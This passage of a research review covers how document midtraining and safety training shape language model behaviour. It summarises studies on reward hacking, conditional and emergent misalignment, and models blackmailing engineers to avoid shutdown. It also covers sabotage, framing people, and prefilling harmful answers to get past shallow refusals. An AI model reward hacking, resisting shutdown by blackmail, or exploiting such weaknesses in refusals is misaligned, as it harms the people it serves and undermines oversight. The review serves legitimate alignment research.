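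*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that documents can add associations. Midtraining is further training on documents between pretraining and post-training. As Jose and Stastny describe the paper, its documents linked unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Later training on the cheese preference alone also strengthened the values.

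In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment on six models. One set of documents connected a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and another connected it with America. They point out that documents about America could make a model more pro-American without any cheese training, which would not show that the documents had changed what the model learned later. To isolate that effect, they calculated

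interaction = *T*(both) − *T*(cheese training only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

where *T* is how strongly the model expresses the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives pro-American answers 20% of the time at first, 40% after the documents, 25% after the cheese training and 60% after both. The two separate effects add up to 25 points but the combined effect is 40, so the interaction is 15 points.

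Across six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the 12 comparisons and marginally positive in one, while the other five showed no reliable effect. Results sometimes differed between the two values within the same model. The interaction was 0.16 for America and −0.04 for affordability in Llama, but 0.01 and 0.20 in Mistral's Nemo. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the materials and trained each version only once, so a few of the failures may be accidents. Still, adding an association is evidently not always easy, even when the model has no earlier one that could interfere with it.

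They also ran a cleaner test, set in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who choose the cheapest crew, and another described clerks who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on each set, then fine-tuned both copies on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the two principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the copy trained on the cost documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had therefore determined which principle each copy learned from the assignments.

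Replacing just 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew cut the model's use of the charter from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, much as Jose and Stastny's model kept its favourable opinion of hacking. Unlike the 164 examples, which directly contradicted the charter, Jose and Stastny's coding tasks did not contradict the claim that hacking is acceptable. Their result must therefore have another cause, either in what Llama already associated with hacking or in the documents.

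The method of later training also matters. In a version of the experiment with a Gemma model, documents about the charter increased use of the charter by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. All the models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning came to prefer the cheapest crew. The consequentialism result shows that new associations can survive reinforcement learning, but the one taught by the charter documents mostly did not affect the model's choices.

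*(Mis)generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) examined a case closer to overriding. Helpful-only training teaches a model to comply with requests, including harmful ones, and can cause emergent misalignment. According to Jose and Stastny, Khursheed and colleagues tried to reduce that misalignment by combining synthetic documents with constitutional fine-tuning, which trains a model on conversations that follow a constitution. Adding the documents did not help. Compared with models that received only the constitutional fine-tuning, models that received both showed more misalignment of the kind that appears only under certain prompts.

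If models already associate unlimited compliance with bad character, this fits the view that training on documents is a poor way to break existing associations. It also fits the simpler explanation that training on conversations tends to change an assistant's behaviour more than training on documents does.

### Whether the documents strengthened the link

The difficulty of overriding an association explains why documents might fail to protect a model, but not why they would make it worse than an untreated one. If the old association had merely survived, treated and untreated models should have become about equally misaligned.

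Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break. One sign is that an inoculation prompt worked on the original model but was unreliable on the model trained on the documents, although the prompt and the documents carried much the same message. Another is that the model trained on the documents was misaligned in one scenario before any reinforcement learning. Diluting the documents with more ordinary text did not remove this misalignment, even when they made up only 1% of the mixture.

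The content of the documents makes this plausible. Jose and Stastny's published example is an imaginary magazine essay from 2035 about how researchers came to value reward hacking after first seeing it as a catastrophic threat. The essay has to describe the old view at length to argue against it. A model trained to predict such text learns the words that connect hacking with danger as well as the argument against that connection.

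Golechha and colleagues found that training on about 70,000 documents about reward hacking increased misalignment in two of four models, the larger Olmo and the larger GPT-OSS, before any reinforcement learning. The documents explained how to hack but were neutral on whether hacking is acceptable, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that training on many documents about hacking can be enough to cause some harm.

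The documents may also have implanted a different belief from the one the experiment needed. In the magazine essay, good AI systems report the loopholes they find to their developers instead of silently exploiting them. The reinforcement learning rewarded Llama for passing the tests, whether or not it reported the flaw. A model could accept the essay's argument and still classify the hacking it was trained to do as the bad kind. The model's more favourable ratings of such examples count against this explanation but don't rule it out, because a general positive association with the word "hacking" could have raised them. Jose and Stastny accept that documents about the specific hacks in their tasks might have worked better.

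### Beliefs and removable cues

Another difference between inoculation prompts and documents is that researchers remove the prompt before they test the model, so the model can learn to hack when the prompt is present and behave normally when it is absent. Documents change the weights, so their message is equally available during training and testing and gives the model no such cue. If inoculation prompting relies on that cue, the failure of documents to replace it is weaker evidence of how deeply the model believed them.

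Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant prompts gave no protection, even though these prompts were also absent at test time. A boundary therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the prompt also has to account for the behaviour. The boundary still seems to matter, though, because they could bring misalignment back in an inoculated model with a later prompt about code security.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, added a new token to the vocabulary of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super and trained the model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a special mode marked by that token. They then trained the model on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. On tests unrelated to the advice, 17% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model given the same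 prompts but not trained on the documents.

The documents worked because they gave meaning to a previously meaningless token, which supports the idea that adding an association is easier than overriding one. When O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward harmful advice, the broadest set of documents also kept misalignment outside the special mode low in every run, whereas inoculation prompting failed in at least one. Documents can therefore limit what a model learns from reinforcement learning, at least when a cue marks the training as a special case.

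Some of the benefit came more from the cue than from any belief about misbehaviour. Supervised training on risky advice still caused less broad misalignment when the documents described harmless habits that appeared only in the special mode, such as relating every question to baking, or described no change in behaviour at all. The average reduction was 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. In reinforcement learning, however, these harmless documents did not reliably protect the model.

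The boundary was also imperfect, since telling the model that it was "in quarantine mode" without using the special token raised its misaligned answers from 17% to 37%. The method did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. With supervised fine-tuning, it did no better than inoculation prompting.

More documents helped only up to a point. Broad misalignment fell to 19% with 300 million tokens of documents but was back up to 26% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the model may learn the descriptions of misbehaviour better than the condition attached to them. Other researchers have found that models often fail to learn negations from documents, a problem they call negation neglect. Negation neglect could explain why Jose and Stastny's documents strengthened the link between hacking and danger, since those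 documents describe the link in order to deny it.

Jose and Stastny's experiment could separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the belief. One group of models would read that hacking is acceptable everywhere, and another that it is acceptable only in sessions marked by a new token. Both would then learn to hack with the token in the prompt and be tested for misalignment without it. If only the second group stayed aligned, the cue would explain much of inoculation's effect. If both became misaligned, the older association between hacking and bad character would be the more likely cause.

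## How long safety training lasts

Jose and Stastny's documents gave a model a favourable opinion of reward hacking that held up in conversation but did not shape later learning as intended. Developers face a similar problem when they train models to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and have good character. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when the user pushes back, when the request comes in an unfamiliar setting, or after someone fine-tunes the model for another job. Safety training can withstand one of these challenges and not another, so calling it "shallow" means little without saying which it failed to withstand.

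It is plausible that changes to a model's representations outlast changes to its outputs, but few experiments test this because most studies of durability measure only behaviour.

### Challenges within a conversation

The best-known claim that safety training is shallow concerns refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Much of the refusal seemed to depend on that opening. When they made the pretrained base model start its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training only needed to supply the first few words.

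To find out where safety training had changed the models, they took harmful answers and compared the aligned model with its base model at each position. Both models receive the same request and the same answer up to position *k*, and each assigns a probability *p*(*v*) to every possible next token *v*. The difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*<sub>aligned</sub>(*v*) · log [*p*<sub>aligned</sub>(*v*) / *p*<sub>base</sub>(*v*)]

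The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the aligned model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. As an invented example, suppose only two tokens are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. At the first position, the base model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.10 and the aligned model gives it 0.95, so the divergence is about 2.0. Further into the harmful answer, the base model gives it 0.60 and the aligned model 0.65, so the divergence is only 0.005.

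In both the Llama and Gemma models, divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and it leaves a model vulnerable if an answer begins without a refusal. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the chance that an aligned model would continue it rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer. Training on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals extended the change to later tokens and often made the models more robust.

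Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for the pattern. A model learns little from a word it already expects, and once a refusal has begun, the base model expects most of the rest. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − *ε*, they prove that the gradient of its later predictions at the start of training is smaller than

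*C* · √(2*ε*)

where *C* limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to its weights. With *ε* = 0.02, the limit is 0.2*C*. However, the later probabilities they measured in two Llama models were nearer 0.5, and with *ε* = 0.5 the limit is *C* itself, which rules out very little. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings mean the same. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also blames gradients that concentrate on early tokens. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't show how strong the effect is in real training.

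Newer training methods need not produce the same pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to work through safety questions, reports divergence that stays high throughout the response on safety data and low on general tasks. The training evidently affected later tokens. But the measure counts any change in wording, so a model that had only adopted a new style of reasoning would also score high.

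How far into a response a model behaves safely is also different from what it represents internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) stopped models at various points in a response, inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and read the activations there. A linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless responses at the marker, and the separation became clear as the response went on. At the last word the model had written, the activations for the two still overlapped. So a model can keep writing a harmful answer while carrying usable information that the answer is harmful.

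Trained character can hold up well under challenge. The personas in *Open Character Training* mostly persisted when the models were told to drop any role-play. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, which persisted under adversarial pressure. Both results are behavioural, and the link to a deeper change in representation is only inferred. The nearest measured link comes from Sturgeon and colleagues' historical personas, which defended a false claim somewhat more often when its truth score was higher. That correlation was weak and concerned old scientific errors rather than safety training.

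### New contexts

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this behaviour in the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat, but in the scenario the model acts as an agent with tools. The paper compares ways of closing the gap in Claude Sonnet 4, measuring the model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing somebody for a crime.

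| Added training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of cases with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an assistant declining to misbehave in a situation much like the tests, yet the rate of misbehavior fell by only a third. Examples in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons worked far better. The advice examples were the least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, but they matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data.

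Training on the advice examples also led to the best overall score on a separate automated audit, whereas training on cases like the tests did not reduce misalignment there. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on cases like the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The full method used training on advice about ethical subjects, with each answer rewritten by Claude to fit its constitution as closely as possible. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

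Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to give answers consistent with it and to blackmail less, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly internalized it. The correlation is weak evidence of this, because larger or better sets of documents could improve recall and behavior separately.

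Other results suggest that the models had not fully adopted the character. The trained models, and even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. None of these tests examined the models' activations.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement in a statement of research priorities, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. It is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that an obvious method generalised badly and then identified methods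 that generalised better.

Baines and colleagues measured the problem in their invented trading world, where models had read a charter of seven rules. They then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of five of the rules, which GLM-4.5-Air learned fully. It followed the two undemonstrated rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read the charter. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' examples of AIs following those two rules with descriptions, so some of the apparent generalisation from principles had depended on examples.

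Narrow generalisation can also make a remedy look more complete than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. All three could bring misalignment close to zero on standard questions, but it returned when the questions resembled the training data. They trained one GPT-4o model on recipes, a fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

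They call this conditional misalignment. Its size varied a good deal between remedies:

| Model and training | Standard questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code as 20% of a mixture with good chat examples | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

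For the two GPT-4o models, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. Dilution hid the problem but removed little of it. Later training on good examples removed nearly all of it, and what remained was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

The last row qualifies Betley and colleagues' finding that training on insecure code caused no emergent misalignment when users had asked for the code. GPT-4.1 did show misalignment, but only when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. In GPT-4o it barely appeared, at 0.3%.

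Inoculation prompting left the strongest cues. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless facts that fit Hitler's biography, using a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the training prompt was restored, the inoculated models gave the name almost every time. Some also gave it when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so the prompt's wording apparently served as a cue even when its meaning was reversed.

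Training a model on answers it had written itself weakened such cues in some models. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers, and 21.6% of the time after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, but neither change removed the effect.

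Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn different personas for different cues. They did not look for these personas in the activations, so a link between conditional misalignment and shallow representation is only inferred from behaviour. *Knowingly Wrong* did measure a link between representation and behaviour in new contexts, finding that a model's remaining belief in the truth correlated with its misalignment on unrelated questions. But that study covers how bad behaviour spreads after training on a falsehood. Nobody has shown that a probe reading taken after safety training predicts how far good behaviour will spread.

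### Further training

After safety training, developers usually train a model further for reasoning and coding, and customers fine-tune it for their own work. One proposal for making good behaviour last is to teach it earlier, by including documents about well-behaved AIs in base training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models trained on many such documents were better aligned than models with post-training alone, and the effect persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit.

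Tomek Korbak and colleagues tested whether this would survive the longer training that reasoning models go through. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), they made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action, and the second on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

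The documents' effect faded as the tests became less like them:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the three models came out in the expected order. The gaps were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*, where aligned models had scored about 75% and misaligned ones about 60%.
- On five of seven chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same. The aligned version did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned version did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
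- On tests of agents, which included covert rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly.

Models trained on either set of documents had chat scores at least as good as those of the model trained on neither. The OpenAI researchers suggest that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent subject, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. They call the results preliminary, and a different mixture or more documents might have a stronger effect.

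The multiple-choice gap remained after reinforcement learning, so later training had not erased everything the documents taught. The agent tests showed no difference, which may be because reasoning training removed the documents' effect or because they never had one in that setting. Running the same agent tests immediately after training on the documents would help distinguish these explanations.

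*Teaching Claude Why* reports more lasting gains. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on constitutional documents and on good examples of conversation, then applied reinforcement learning. The improvements persisted on the blackmail-style tests, on questions about the constitution and on the automated audit. However, the reinforcement learning used tasks chosen to make the model harmless, so it rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described. The tasks in the OpenAI study did not reward that behaviour. Anthropic's documents also explained a particular character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described the choices of various fictional AIs.

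Researchers have given less attention to the harder case, in which good behaviour has to survive a long period of unrelated training. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that devise training to correct alignment failures, but said it had not tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A model can also keep a principle but stop acting on it. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma model with reinforcement learning on assignments where the charter and the cheapest choice agreed. When the two conflicted, the model still wrote about the charter in its reasoning, and sometimes quoted it word for word, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants could still tell what was true after training for user satisfaction, but reported it less reliably. Neither study tracked these changes in the models' activations.

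Developers have known for some years that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether such models stop distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, or still distinguish them but refuse less. They examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. Fine-tuning on general instruction data usually had this effect, while fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions usually did not.

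The researchers fitted probes for harmfulness on each original model, froze them, and applied them to the fine-tuned versions at two places: the last token of the request, and the last token before the answer begins. If *d*′ is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations, then

retention = *d*′<sub>fine-tuned</sub> / *d*′<sub>original</sub>

so a value of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as before. The table gives median retention.

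| Probe | End of request, refusals kept | End of request, refusals weakened | Before answer, refusals kept | Before answer, refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, harmfulness | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Retrained, harmfulness | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Frozen, length of request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests was intact in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones. Across the 138 models, those that retained less of the distinction at that point tended to comply more (rank correlation −0.87). At the end of the request, the correlation was only 0.16. Laubrock found a similar difference between the text and the answer cue in judgements of authorship.

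A retrained probe recovers part of the lost separation, so some of the information had only changed direction. Fine-tuning also disturbed the reading of an unrelated property, the length of the request, so any training on answers seems to alter what is represented at this position. But the harmfulness reading followed the loss of refusals much more closely than the length reading did.

This is the strongest measured link between representation and durability in safety training, but it has two limits. First, the reading before the answer behaves like an inclination to refuse, so we would expect it to fall when refusals do. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful, while the reading at the end of the request flagged 1% to 6%. Second, Cao and colleagues do not claim that either decline causes the other.

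The link also holds mostly for readings taken after fine-tuning. Readings taken from a fine-tuned model before it answered separated the harmful requests it complied with from those it refused, with a median AUC between 0.70 and 0.96 depending on the original model. The original model's readings of the same requests gave an AUC of only 0.45 to 0.68, so how strongly a model registered a request before fine-tuning was a poor guide to whether its refusal would last.

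*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tunes a model while preserving the structure in its activations that supports refusal. After training on mathematics problems this way, two models kept much more of their safety than under ordinary fine-tuning and still scored competitively on mathematics. This is some evidence that damage to that structure weakens refusals, although the constraint might also help simply by limiting how much the model changes. Ordinary training on the same problems caused a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B in this study but almost none in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so how much safety a model loses depends on details of the training as well as on the data.

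The surviving distinction at the end of the request may be useful to developers, because a probe fitted there on the original model can still flag harmful requests after a customer's fine-tuning has made the model more willing to answer them. The probe was less reliable on requests from sources it had not seen, where it kept a median of 84% of its original separation in the models with weakened refusals. Whether developers can use the same signal to restore the refusals is untested.
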